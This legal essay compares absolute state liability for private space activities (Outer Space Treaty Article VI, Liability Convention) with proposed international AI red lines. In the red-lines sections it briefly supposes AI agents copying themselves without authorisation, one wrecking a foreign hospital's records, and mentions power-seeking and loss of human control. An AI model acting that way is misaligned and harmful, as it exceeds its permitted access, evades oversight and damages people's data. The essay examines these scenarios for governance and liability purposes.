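# Absolute State Liability for Private Space Activities as a Model for AI Red Lines

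## State responsibility, liability without fault and AI red lines

Under absolute state liability, a state must pay for damage even if nobody can show that it did anything wrong. Such rules are rare in international law. The best-known one covers spaceflight. If a satellite crashes in another country, the launching state (broadly, the state that launched it, paid for the launch or provided the launch site) owes compensation for the damage on the ground, even if a private company built and owned the satellite. Since September 2025, a campaign of scientists, former heads of government and civil-society groups has been asking states to agree on "red lines" for artificial intelligence, a short list of things that no AI system may do and that nobody may use one to do. Private companies build most of the systems in question, so the space rule raises the question of whether their governments should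 pay when a system crosses a line.

### A broken rule and a bill for damage

Suppose a storage basin gives way at a privately owned chemical plant on a river, a few kilometres upstream of a border. Solvent flows into the neighbouring country, kills the fish and forces a town to shut its waterworks for two weeks. Nobody in the upstream government wanted the spill or knew about it.

The downstream government might complain that its neighbour broke a rule. That complaint concerns state responsibility, the legal consequences a state faces for breaching an international obligation. The standard text is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, completed in 2001. Responsibility in this sense "results exclusively from a wrongful act contrary to international law". Under Articles 1 and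 2, the wrongful act can be an action or an omission, but the law must treat it as the state's own conduct, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and repair the harm, usually with money.

The downstream government could also claim compensation without arguing that anyone broke a rule. International liability is a state's duty to compensate for damage even when the activity that caused it was lawful. For example, it is lawful to run a chemical plant or to permit one, but two neighbouring states can agree by treaty that each will pay for any damage that plants on its territory do to the other's water.

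State responsibility and liability without fault may both end in a payment, which is one reason people confuse them. Responsibility arises when a state breaches an obligation, and it can exist without damage. For example, a state that promised to inspect its chemical plants and never hired an inspector is in breach before any solvent escapes. Liability requires damage, because otherwise there is nothing to compensate. The distinction matters for AI because a system could do something that every government had forbidden without hurting anyone.

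### How much the claimant has to prove

Liability rules differ in how much the victim must prove. Under fault liability, a town harmed by a plant in another country must prove that the defendant intended the harm or failed to take due care. In practice, the town needs the plant's maintenance logs or an engineer willing to testify that the manager ignored a cracked wall. All of that evidence is abroad and under the defendant's control.

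Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. Once the town shows that the solvent came from this plant and what the closure cost, the defendant must pay unless it has a recognised defence, such as war, an extraordinary flood or sabotage. Absolute liability, the term used in the 1972 Liability Convention, also requires no proof of fault but allows very few defences. Many lawyers use "strict" and "absolute" interchangeably, and the only practical difference is how many defences each allows. Under both standards, the town must still prove causation. If three plants upstream use the same solvent, it has to show which one leaked.

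Due diligence, by contrast, is a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, so a state does not breach it merely because harm occurs. If the upstream government licensed the plant, inspected it every year and ordered repairs to the basin, it has done its duty even though the river is dead. If the plant is also bankrupt, the town gets nothing. If the government had no inspectorate, or had one that took bribes, it has probably failed in its duty. Due diligence therefore belongs with responsibility, although for the claimant it feels much like fault liability, because someone has to find out what the regulator knew and what a reasonable regulator would have done.

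### When private conduct counts as a state's own

International law does not usually attribute private conduct to a state, which would mean treating it as the state's own. According to Wedenig's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, a commentary from McGill University's air and space law institute, a state answers for its organs, for bodies that exercise governmental authority and for people acting under its instruction or control, but not generally for private parties. The UN General Assembly's text of Article 8 (2001) also covers people acting under a state's direction, and the encyclopedia entry *State responsibility* adds private conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts. The threshold for control is high. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to attribute the acts of the contra rebels to the United States, even though it had financed, trained and equipped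 them. By that standard, a licence or a government contract would hardly turn an AI company's conduct into its government's. The home state, meaning the state with jurisdiction over the company that develops or runs the system, is therefore usually answerable only for its own failure to take care. Wedenig notes in a footnote that when a state had a duty to prevent something, its responsibility arises from its own omission rather than from the private act. Space is the exception, because Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states directly responsible for private activities there.

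### What an AI red line is

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the campaign's founding text, comes with a definition of red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. States agree on these prohibitions internationally. Lines on behaviour limit what a system may do, whoever asks it, and lines on use limit what people may do with a system that is working as its makers intended. A crossing is an event in which an AI system does something a red line prohibits, or someone uses it to do so.

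Unauthorised self-replication occurs when an AI system copies itself without human approval. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, treats it as one of the easier behaviours to define, since copying is an identifiable action with an identifiable result. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define. An agent that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task has arguably sought power, and a tester would have to decide whether that counts.

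Proposed red lines on self-replication differ in whether they prohibit the act or the capability. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and other members of a council on AI, proposes that systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. The longer list in the campaign's FAQ, which also accompanies its French text, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, would prohibit developing or deploying systems *capable* of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. The first line is crossed only when a system copies itself, whereas a company crosses the second by building a model with that ability, even if the model never leaves the laboratory. A regulator may well prefer the broader prohibition, but it is of little use in a compensation rule, because a capability that has never been exercised has no victims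 to compensate.

Mass surveillance of public spaces is an example of a prohibited use. The software may be able to track every passer-by, but the red line forbids anyone to use it for that purpose. People cross this line by deploying the software, often on behalf of a police force or a ministry. Their conduct is then easy to attribute to the state, because these bodies are state organs. Attribution is harder when a private firm runs the cameras for its own purposes.

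Russell and his co-authors want red lines to be clear, obviously justified and universal, and they concede that some of their candidates fall short. Whether an answer counts as advice on building a weapon of mass destruction, for instance, depends on what the person asking already knows. Their list also includes a red line against breaking into computer systems, the one closest to the AI incidents of 2026.

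One objection to using liability at all is that red lines are meant to prevent harm, and the OECD-hosted article argues that liability, fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviours that lead to an irreversible loss of human control. This seems right for a catastrophe of that size, since there might be no claimant left and no court to hear a claim. The objection is weaker for less severe violations, such as an agent copying itself into a foreign hospital's network and wrecking the patient records. The article also strengthens the case for planning for these violations. It would require developers to demonstrate in advance that their systems will stay within the red lines, but concedes that developers of many current systems built on large language models probably cannot. If so, some violations will happen before prevention works, and somebody will bear the losses.

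### The Global Call and its deadline

The campaign launched on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories. More than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations had later signed. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

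They demand an international agreement on red lines, in operation and with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French text asks for a "political" agreement, which need not be legally binding. The FAQ describes a still weaker outcome for the same date, either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations or a joint ministerial statement by willing states that opens talks on a binding treaty. The organisers envisage enforcement through a treaty, national regulators that license, audit and punish, and a technical inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with no provision for one state to compensate another.

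As of early December 2026, governments are far from the agreement the campaign asked for and will almost certainly miss its deadline, though they have issued many appeals. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies behind a Paris Call that covers independent evaluation, incident reporting and clearer responsibilities. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, but according to *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026), the French presidency's communiqué specified neither a timetable nor sanctions. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (dpa-AFX) later reported that 18 heads of state and government had joined.

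At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. A framework that took the full year would come almost a year after the campaign's deadline. On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build these systems. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as fields in which the world had held makers to account. He did not propose that the companies' home states pay.

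Governments are deeply divided over AI governance. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian-sponsored resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) and 42 according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly takes it up in December. Much of the dispute was about sharing technology and preventing monopolies, so adopting the resolution would do little for red lines. According to CNews, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI at the Security Council in September, while China's argued for restrictions and close cooperation. The American position is a serious obstacle, because a treaty binds only the states that join it and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States. On 1 December, EU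 ministers proposed a global agreement on controlling the technology's development, according to a Politico story relayed by Хартия'97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026). That comes closest to the campaign's second route, but negotiations have not begun.

Weapons that select and attack targets without human control, one item on the campaign's list, have a much longer diplomatic history. States have discussed them for well over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where every decision needs consensus. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) counted nearly 100 countries in favour of quickly adopting binding rules, but on 21 November 2026 the parties agreed only to two more years of talks. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026),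 Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is not settled. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives 2028 as the target.

The weapons talks settled one point that also applies to civilian AI. In 2019, their group of governmental experts produced 11 guiding principles, one of which holds that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. According to *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022), the experts added in 2022 that a state is also responsible for its wrongful acts when they involve autonomous weapons. This largely settles the question for armies, because a commander is part of the state, and Pacholska argues that the commander's duty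 to authorise a weapon's use lawfully keeps the state responsible for the effects. A private developer has no such commander. The principle rules out holding the machine responsible, but it leaves open whether the engineer, the company, the customer who gave the instruction, or the home state is liable.

Existing law lets the home state easily avoid that list. Suppose the state had sensible rules and the company followed them, but the agent still copied itself into the foreign hospital. No state organ acted and no regulator was careless, so if the company cannot pay, the hospital is in the same position as the town with the closed waterworks. Could international law hold a state liable for a private crossing of a red line without proof that the state was at fault?

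## How states came to answer for private space activity, 1962 to 1967

In the 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space, while the United States wanted to allow them. The two governments agreed to allow companies provided that a state answered for what they did, and this compromise became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Lawyers still disagree about how far the article goes, including whether a government that took every reasonable precaution is responsible when a company breaks the treaty anyway.

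### From a Soviet ban to a shared text

The argument took place in a UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space and its legal subcommittee. McDonald (2025), in *Democracy's Final Frontier*, a McGill University thesis on private companies and space law, quotes the drafts that governments proposed in 1962. The Soviet text reserved all space activities "solely and exclusively" to states. It would have outlawed private activity that had already begun, since the first commercial satellite reached orbit that year.

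Britain offered a compromise under which states would have equal rights in space for themselves and their nationals, and would exercise those rights in accordance with international law. As McDonald points out, this text had no rule attributing a company's conduct to its government. The American counter-proposal made a state responsible for any launch from its territory and any launch it assisted or permitted, which McDonald takes to include private launches. If that is right, the United States was willing from the start to answer for companies, at least for their launches, and its disagreement with the Soviet Union was over whether companies could operate in space at all.

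A revised Soviet draft of 1963 still reserved space to states. By the end of that year, however, the Soviet delegation was prepared to consider admitting private companies if the "appropriate State" controlled their activity and bore international responsibility for it, according to the committee record cited by Robison in *Changing Responsibility for a Changing Environment*. On 13 December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a Declaration of Legal Principles for space. Its fifth paragraph contained this compromise, and its eighth set a rule on damage. Such a declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, although two NASA lawyers, Dembling and Arons (1967), regarded it as evidence of customary law in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*.

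In 1966, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty article that allowed for non-governmental bodies. Dembling and Arons trace that article back to the Declaration's fifth paragraph, so the Soviet Union had accepted private companies more than two years earlier. McDonald dates the compromise to the 1966 proposal.

The legal subcommittee, with 28 member states, met in Geneva from 12 July to 4 August 1966 to turn the principles into a treaty. It had two drafts, which the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966) lists by title. The Soviet draft dealt with the whole of outer space and the American one only with the Moon and other celestial bodies. The American draft contained nothing like Article VI, but the American delegate readily accepted the Soviet version and asked only to replace "nongovernmental bodies corporate" with "nongovernmental entities", because "corporate" did not adequately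 describe such bodies. The Soviet delegate agreed, which ended debate on the clauses about private activity.

The United States probably found it easy to accept responsibility for private operators because it had little to lose. The obvious private operator at the time was the Communications Satellite Corporation, which federal agencies already authorised and regulated. Negotiators argued much more over tracking stations. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted a station for one space power to offer the same facilities to the others, and that dispute nearly prevented agreement on the treaty. The General Assembly endorsed the finished text on 19 December 1966. According to UNOOSA, the UN's office for space affairs, the treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October. Governments had accepted responsibility for an industry that barely existed, which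 is much easier than accepting it for an established one such as AI.

### What Article VI requires

The first sentence of Article VI makes states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether governmental agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. The same sentence makes states responsible for assuring that these activities conform to the treaty. McDonald treats this as a separate obligation and reports that lawyers disagree about what it requires. Some think a state breaches it whenever a private company violates the treaty. Others think it is a duty of due diligence, which requires the state only to take all reasonable steps to secure compliance.

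The article then requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for the activities of private operators. Dembling and Arons conceded that these terms are open to interpretation, but thought they required at least a licence and enforced compliance with government rules. They also noted that the clause prohibits unregulated private spaceflight permanently, even after private flights have become commonplace. Because supervision has to continue, a government that licenses a satellite and then never monitors it has not done its duty, however careful it was before the launch.

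The last sentence of Article VI concerns international organisations, and it caused more trouble than the clauses on companies. The Soviet delegation wanted organisations to bear responsibility but refused to let them join the treaty on an equal footing with states. Responsibility for compliance therefore falls on both the organisation, which cannot join the treaty, and those of its members that have joined. Article XIII fills part of this gap. Dembling and Arons read the two provisions together as obliging member states to use their best efforts to make the organisation comply. Members without enough votes to do so might have to dissociate themselves from its actions or even resign. Governments therefore cannot escape their obligations by setting up a joint satellite agency.

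### Which state answers for which company

The treaty defines neither "national activities" nor "appropriate State". McDonald presumes that the appropriate state is normally the one whose national activity it is, so identifying that state depends mainly on what makes an activity national.

The case of Swarm Technologies, an American company, shows how awkward it can be to assign a private space activity to one state. In December 2017 the US communications regulator refused it permission to launch four satellites so small that they would be hard to track and might endanger other spacecraft. Swarm had them launched from India on an Indian rocket. This was an American activity if the company's nationality decides the matter, but at least the launch was Indian if territory does.

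Other treaties are clearer. McDonald notes that the Antarctic Treaty and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea specify whether jurisdiction rests on territory, nationality or both. For space, Robison goes through the candidates and finds a weakness in each:

| What makes an activity "national" | Robison's objection |
|---|---|
| A state has registered the spacecraft | States that launch together choose which of them registers it, so a company could look for a bankrupt or lax one |
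| The people or companies involved are the state's nationals | It misses foreigners working from the state's territory, and can make several states responsible at once |
| The state has effective jurisdiction, with territory ranking above registration and registration above nationality | It can put too much weight on the country that merely hosted the launch |

The most workable test is probably the one in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, where Wedenig assigns responsibility to the state with jurisdiction and control over the company. Only that state can license the company and keep watching it, so responsibility falls on a government able to carry it out. By this test, he argues, the state where a developer works is responsible under Article VI for AI written specifically for spacecraft, even though the work takes place on Earth. He concedes that a team spread over several countries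 could make several states responsible.

Wedenig counts anything aimed primarily at outer space as an activity "in" it, a wider definition than many lawyers would accept. McDonald objects that it would cover radio astronomy, and prefers to include only activities that take place in space or make it accessible or usable. Navigation software might meet this narrower test too, since a spacecraft cannot fly without it, but it would be much harder to argue that a general-purpose AI model meets it just because an operator happened to install one.

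### Private conduct as the state's own

On the traditional reading of Article VI, private space conduct counts as the conduct of the state. Robison quotes the space lawyer Bin Cheng, who wrote that private national activities "are assimilated to governmental space activities". A company's breach of the treaty is then a breach by its state, whether or not the government instructed or controlled the company. Von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, calls states "uniquely, directly, and comprehensively responsible" for private activities in space. McDonald stresses that Article VI only determines whose conduct it was, so the claimant must still show a breach.

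Under the alternative reading, which is much narrower, a state answers only for conduct that general international law attributes to it and for its own failure to authorise or supervise private companies. Nelson's Völkerrechtsblog article credits the argument to Curtis Schmeichel, who wrote in 2010 that "national activities" means activities of the nation and not those of its nationals. Article II of the treaty gives him some support, because it forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, which lawyers often take to mean appropriation by states.

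Steven Bartz later added an argument, based on the article's structure, that states bear full responsibility for governmental activities but have only procedural duties towards private ones. His evidence is that the word "national" appears only in the opening sentence, while the clause on authorisation and supervision refers only to "activities".

Robison reaches a similar position on policy grounds. He admits that the text and the drafters' intent could support the traditional reading, and that this reading worked while most space activity had clear ties to one government. Now that companies fly without government help and operate across borders, he thinks it is unfair to make a state answer for them automatically. He proposes that states adopt a test based on government control, mainly through their own legislation.

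The traditional reading is stronger, mainly because the opening sentence of Article VI expressly includes activities that non-governmental entities carry on. If this meant only companies acting on a government's orders, as Schmeichel could reply, the words would add almost nothing, because general law already attributes those companies' conduct to the state. Bartz credits the drafters with more precision than they had. Nelson points out that Article VI refers to "international organizations" and Article XIII to "international intergovernmental organizations", apparently without any difference in meaning.

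The negotiating history supports the same reading. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered to admit companies if states both controlled private activity and took responsibility for it. The alternative reading provides for little more than control. Two Soviet lawyers, Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov, later wrote in a textbook that responsibility for private space activity "nevertheless rests entirely with the state". They were hardly neutral, and one government's intentions cannot settle the meaning of a treaty that dozens of others signed. But the United States accepted the Soviet article almost unchanged, with no recorded objection on this point.

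McDonald also cites national licensing laws, including one in Liechtenstein, which has never joined the treaty, as evidence that states accept automatic responsibility for their companies, even under customary international law. That seems to overstate what the laws prove, because a government that believed it only had to authorise and supervise its companies would pass the same kind of law.

### When the regulator did everything reasonable

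Nelson doubts that the choice of reading changes many outcomes. A state may not authorise a company to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and if it fails to notice a violation, other states will accuse it of failing to supervise. His example is an arms manufacturer testing weapons on the Moon, which Article IV prohibits. He thinks a state that authorised the test or failed to detect it may well be responsible under either reading.

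A small change to the example separates the two. Suppose a company gets a licence to land a geological survey robot on the Moon. The regulator's engineers study the plans, inspect the robot twice and monitor its transmissions after landing. But the company has forged part of the plans and hidden a small gun in the drill housing. Once the robot is in place, the company fires the gun at a target to show a customer that it works. Nobody is hurt and no other country's property is damaged.

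On the traditional reading, the company's state has tested a weapon on the Moon. It has breached Article IV, and its engineers' diligence is no defense. Because there are no victims to compensate, it may have to do little more than make sure the testing stops.

On the alternative reading, the company's weapon test on the Moon does not violate the Outer Space Treaty. The state has not breached the treaty because it licensed the company for geology, did not instruct it to test weapons, did not control it, and supervised it properly. The company has not breached the treaty either, because the treaty binds only states.

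Both readings would have made the state responsible if the regulator had skipped its inspections. Nelson is therefore right about careless governments, but the readings lead to different results when the government was careful. He recognizes the loophole that would exist if the duty to conform to the treaty covered only governmental activities. The duty would then miss most of what now happens in space, since commercial providers account for about 70% of launches.

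McDonald would soften the traditional reading with a general principle that nobody is responsible for what they could not possibly have prevented. In the Swarm case, the United States had refused permission, so McDonald thinks it could not have been responsible if the satellites had gone on to violate the treaty. This is hard to reconcile with McDonald's own view that Article VI attributes private conduct automatically, because once the conduct is the state's own, its regulator's efforts should no longer matter. Even if the principle applies, it excuses much less than reasonable care would. It would not excuse the state in the Moon example, because the regulator could have taken the drill apart, even though it had no reason to.

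### Article VII and damage

If the robot had landed on another country's rover, that country could have invoked Article VII. The article makes every launching state "internationally liable" for damage that the object or its parts cause to another party to the treaty, or to its people and companies, on Earth, in the air or in space.

Liability under Article VII depends on the launch, regardless of the company's nationality. If one of Swarm's satellites had damaged a French spacecraft, France could have invoked Article VII against India, which provided the rocket and the launch site, even though India had no general authority over the American company that owned the satellite. France would not have had to show that the satellite was one of India's "national activities".

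The liability provision did not say whether an injured state would have to prove fault. Like Article VI, it came almost word for word from the Soviet draft, and the American delegate accepted it on 25 July, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the sixty-seventh meeting* (1966). The Indian delegate asked what "internationally" meant, and said that he could accept the article only if it meant "absolutely". Several delegations shared his concern. Others replied that governments were still working out the concept of absolute liability in separate negotiations on a liability treaty, and Australia's delegate recalled that the concept had always needed limits and qualifications to produce a just result.

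Some delegations then proposed that Article VII at least mention the future liability treaty. Lebanon's delegate doubted that a treaty could legally refer to an agreement that did not yet exist, and the American delegate feared that the reference would weaken the article. The delegates left the article unchanged. When the text reached a committee of the General Assembly, a delegate again complained that the article was "vague and ambiguous", according to the United Nations record. The Assembly only asked the space committee to keep working on liability. By 1967, states had agreed that whoever launches an object must pay for the damage it does, but they needed another five years to agree on what the victim would have to prove.

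## What the 1972 Liability Convention requires

The Liability Convention sets two standards of liability, depending on where the damage happens. A government need not prove fault when it claims for a house on the ground, but it must when it claims for a satellite in orbit. The General Assembly adopted the text on 29 November 1971, and it entered into force on 1 September 1972, according to Pedrazzi's encyclopedia entry *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (2008). The Convention had 100 parties as of 1 January 2025, 16 fewer than the Outer Space Treaty, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025).

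### Why states accepted liability without fault

Pedrazzi describes the people whom absolute liability protects as "innocent victims". An example is a farmer whose barn burns down because a fuel tank from a foreign rocket has landed on it. He had no part in the launch and no way to protect the barn. His government could not have kept the rocket away either, because satellites, unlike foreign aircraft, need no permission to pass over a country. In the Convention's preamble, governments conceded that space objects would occasionally cause damage whatever precautions they took.

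Under a fault rule, the farmer, like the town below the chemical plant, would also have needed evidence held by the defendant, and in the farmer's case all of it was abroad. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched most of their satellites on rockets derived from ballistic missiles. Neither would have given a foreign lawyer the drawings of a valve or let its designer testify, so a farmer with a good case would probably have lost.

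The launching governments had reasons to agree. Nearly all launches were government launches, so a rule that held states liable also held liable whoever had taken the risk and chosen the safety measures. The expected cost was low, since most of the planet is ocean or thinly inhabited land. Only six countries had put a satellite into orbit on their own rockets when the General Assembly adopted the text. Most other members launched nothing and could expect to be claimants if they were ever involved.

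Pedrazzi sees one idea behind the whole scheme, that the damage from a dangerous activity that benefits humanity should be redistributed equitably. On this view, which not all commentators share, the launching state pays the same whether or not it broke a rule. Companies now carry out most launches, but the arguments about the victim still hold, because victims are as helpless as before and companies also guard their engineering secrets. The argument about who took the risk is weaker, since the state now often pays for a company's decision.

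### Finding a launching state

A claimant must first identify a launching state, which Article I defines as a state that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. An attempted launch counts, even if the rocket explodes on its way up. In October 1971, a British rocket launched a British satellite from a range in the Australian desert. Under this definition, both countries would have been launching states.

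A space object includes its component parts, the launch vehicle and the vehicle's parts. According to Pedrazzi, the term also covers dead satellites and fragments of broken-up satellites. A launching state remains liable for them after its operator has lost control, and the Convention sets no end date for that liability.

The Convention's definition of a launching state does not mention companies. Pedrazzi finds it strange that the Convention never connects the launching state with the state that is responsible for a private activity under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. This usually does no harm, because the state from whose territory a private rocket takes off is liable. But a platform on the high seas is not in any state's territory, and Bückling and van Fenema, whom Pedrazzi cites, concluded that the Convention does not cover a private launch from one.

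The prevailing answer relies on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. If a company's space activity counts as its state's own, the state has "launched" the object, wherever the launch platform was. By the same reasoning, when a private customer buys a launch, its state "procures" that launch. Pedrazzi once argued for a narrower reading of Article VI, which would reopen the gap for launches from the high seas, at least for careful governments.

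Li (2024), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, would widen the definition to include more parties. Li worries that a country can be liable merely because it provided the launch site for someone else's AI-controlled spacecraft. The concern is fair but has little to do with AI. India had no more control over Swarm's satellites in orbit, though they were very simple machines. A wider definition would add payers and might spread the cost, but it would not by itself release the country that provided the launch site.

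Registration helps a claimant identify a state to pursue. The 1975 Registration Convention obliges launching states to register their space objects, though the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space lists only 76 parties to it. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state of registry keeps jurisdiction and control over the object. Pedrazzi calls registration a means of channelling liability onto a single state, but adds that the other launching states can still be liable. A claimant may therefore pursue one of them instead of the state of registry. Registration thus does much less than channelling normally does, which is to direct all claims to one party, such as the operator of a nuclear plant.

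Under Article XXII, an international organisation can also be liable as a launching state if it declares that it accepts the Convention's rights and obligations, and if most of its members are parties to both the Convention and the Outer Space Treaty. Intersputnik, a satellite communications organisation founded in 1971, made its declaration in 2018, according to its representative's statement to the legal subcommittee, transcribed in the United Nations' *Outer Space*. A claimant must present its claim to the organisation first. If the organisation has not paid within six months after the sum is agreed or a commission determines it, the claimant can demand the money from the members that are parties to the Convention.

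### What counts as damage

Article I defines damage as loss of life, personal injury or other impairment of health, and loss of or damage to property, whether the property belongs to a state, an intergovernmental organisation, a company or a private person. Pedrazzi thinks the drafters mainly had physical impact in mind, and possibly contamination after an impact. Lawyers still debate whether a space object can cause damage in other ways, such as by emitting radio waves, but the causal link must in any case be sufficiently direct.

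Suppose a faulty satellite transmits on a frequency that an airport uses. If a plane crashed as a result, it would count as damaged property, provided the claimant could show that the link was direct enough. If the airport only closed for a day, the airlines would have a much weaker claim for lost income, because no person or plane was harmed. The Convention's definition of damage does not mention the environment either, which is why Canada later had to argue that land strewn with radioactive fragments was damaged property.

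### Absolute liability on the ground, fault in orbit

Article II makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. Airline passengers are bystanders, like people on the ground. Under Article III, a state whose space object damages another state's space object anywhere other than on the Earth's surface is liable only if the damage was its own fault or the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible".

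The liability standard depends on where the damage occurs as well as on what is damaged. If a falling rocket stage destroys a satellite that is still in its factory, Article II applies and the satellite's owner need not prove fault. If the same stage hits the same satellite in orbit, Article III applies, which requires fault. Read literally, neither article covers an astronaut on a spacewalk, because Article III refers to people "on board" a space object.

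A fault rule seems reasonable for orbit because states that operate satellites have accepted the risk of sharing space with other satellites and know far more about spaceflight than people on the ground do. In practice, though, Article III may give them little protection. The Convention does not define fault, and Pedrazzi expects collisions to be hard to judge, especially those involving debris, because there are no clear standards of diligence for outer space. A dead satellite cannot steer out of the way, so if its owner was at fault at all, the mistake probably happened years earlier, when somebody decided how much fuel to keep for moving it to a safer orbit.

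Li thinks autonomous software will add to the difficulty. A state could argue that it breached no standard of care because its spacecraft acted autonomously, so Li proposes standards written specifically for AI. Such standards would help, but the state's argument seems weaker than Li suggests. People chose the software, tested it or failed to, and decided how much to leave to it, and a claimant can look for fault at any of those steps.

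A launching state cannot avoid liability for damage on the ground by arguing that its space object acted autonomously. Li cites Ioana Bratu, Arno Lodder and Tina van der Linden, who wrote in 2021 that they foresaw no particular difficulty in holding states absolutely liable for such objects, however autonomous. Li would still re-examine the rule because it can make a state liable for actions it had no control over, but absolute liability has always done that. An exception for autonomous software would again require victims to find out what happened inside someone else's machine.

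### One satellite and several bills

Suppose a company in state A builds a communications satellite for a customer in state C, and the customer buys a launch from a rocket company in state B. Minutes after lift-off from B, a spent rocket stage falls on a house in state D, destroying it and injuring the owner. D puts the loss at 500,000 euros. The satellite still reaches orbit, and a year later it collides with a satellite worth 200 million euros that state E launched for itself.

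The rocket stage is part of the space object, so Article II covers the damage to the house, and D does not have to prove fault. B is a launching state because the rocket was launched from its territory. On the prevailing reading, C is also a launching state because its company procured the launch. Article V makes B and C jointly and severally liable, so D can claim the full 500,000 euros from either of them.

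State A owes nothing under the Convention, because building a satellite, even badly, does not count as launching it. If A's company had instead sold the satellite for delivery in orbit and bought the launch itself, A would be the state that procured the launch, and C might not be a launching state. Which government is liable can therefore depend on the terms of a private sales contract.

If B pays D, it can claim indemnification from C. The two governments may have agreed beforehand how to divide the compensation. If C had accepted 90%, B would get 450,000 euros back, but D could still have demanded the full amount from B, because the agreement binds only B and C. Without an agreement, Article V gives no formula for dividing the compensation. B might ask for half, and C might reply that its company did not handle the rocket. Whether either government can recover the money from the companies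 depends on its national law and its contracts with them.

E has a harder case because the collision happened in orbit, where liability depends on fault. Suppose E warned C's operator three days beforehand, and the operator's staff went home for the weekend without reading the message. That looks like fault, and it counts against C if C is responsible for the operator. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes C responsible, so C owes E 200 million euros. If nobody was careless, E bears the loss.

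It is less clear whether E could collect from B, and no claim has tested the question. Article V makes joint launchers liable together for "any damage caused", which helps E. But Article III makes a state liable "only" for its own fault or that of people for whom it is responsible, and B's people had no further role once the rocket released the satellite. B seems to have the better argument, because otherwise a country that provided only a launch site would be liable for a foreign operator's carelessness for as long as the satellite stayed in orbit.

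Now suppose that wreckage from E's satellite falls to Earth and crushes a one-million-euro greenhouse in state F. Under Article IV, the states on both sides of the collision are jointly and severally liable to F, and because the greenhouse stood on the ground, F need not prove fault. F can claim the full million from E, even though E was not at fault for the collision. E can then recover according to fault, which here means the full million from C. If E's controllers had been 20% to blame, E would end up paying 200,000 euros. If nobody could establish the shares, each side would bear half. If the wreckage had instead hit one of F's satellites, F would have had to prove fault by one side or the other.

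### Defences and excluded victims

Article VI reduces a launching state's absolute liability to the extent that it proves the damage resulted from gross negligence, or from an act or omission intended to cause damage, by the claimant state or the people it represents. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. Suppose D's police find another piece of B's rocket in a field, a dented tank that still contains fuel. B has warned D in writing not to touch anything, but the police put the tank on display in a primary school, where it leaks and injures eleven children. B pays less, or perhaps nothing, even though the children did nothing wrong.

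The Convention allows no other defence to absolute liability. Unlike the owner of the chemical plant, a launching state cannot plead sabotage, even if a stranger took over the satellite by radio and steered it into a city. The one defence it does allow is unavailable when the damage results from activities of the launching state that violate international law. A state that put a nuclear weapon into orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids, would have to pay in full for the damage it caused when it fell, even if the claimant had been grossly negligent.

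Article VII excludes a launching state's own nationals, so a villager in B whose roof the same rocket damaged can seek compensation only under national law. It also excludes foreigners while they are taking part in the object's operation, and those who are near a planned launch or recovery area at the launching state's invitation. These invited foreigners have at least some idea of the danger. The villager in B may know as little about it as the house owner in D, but he is excluded because the Convention settles claims between states.

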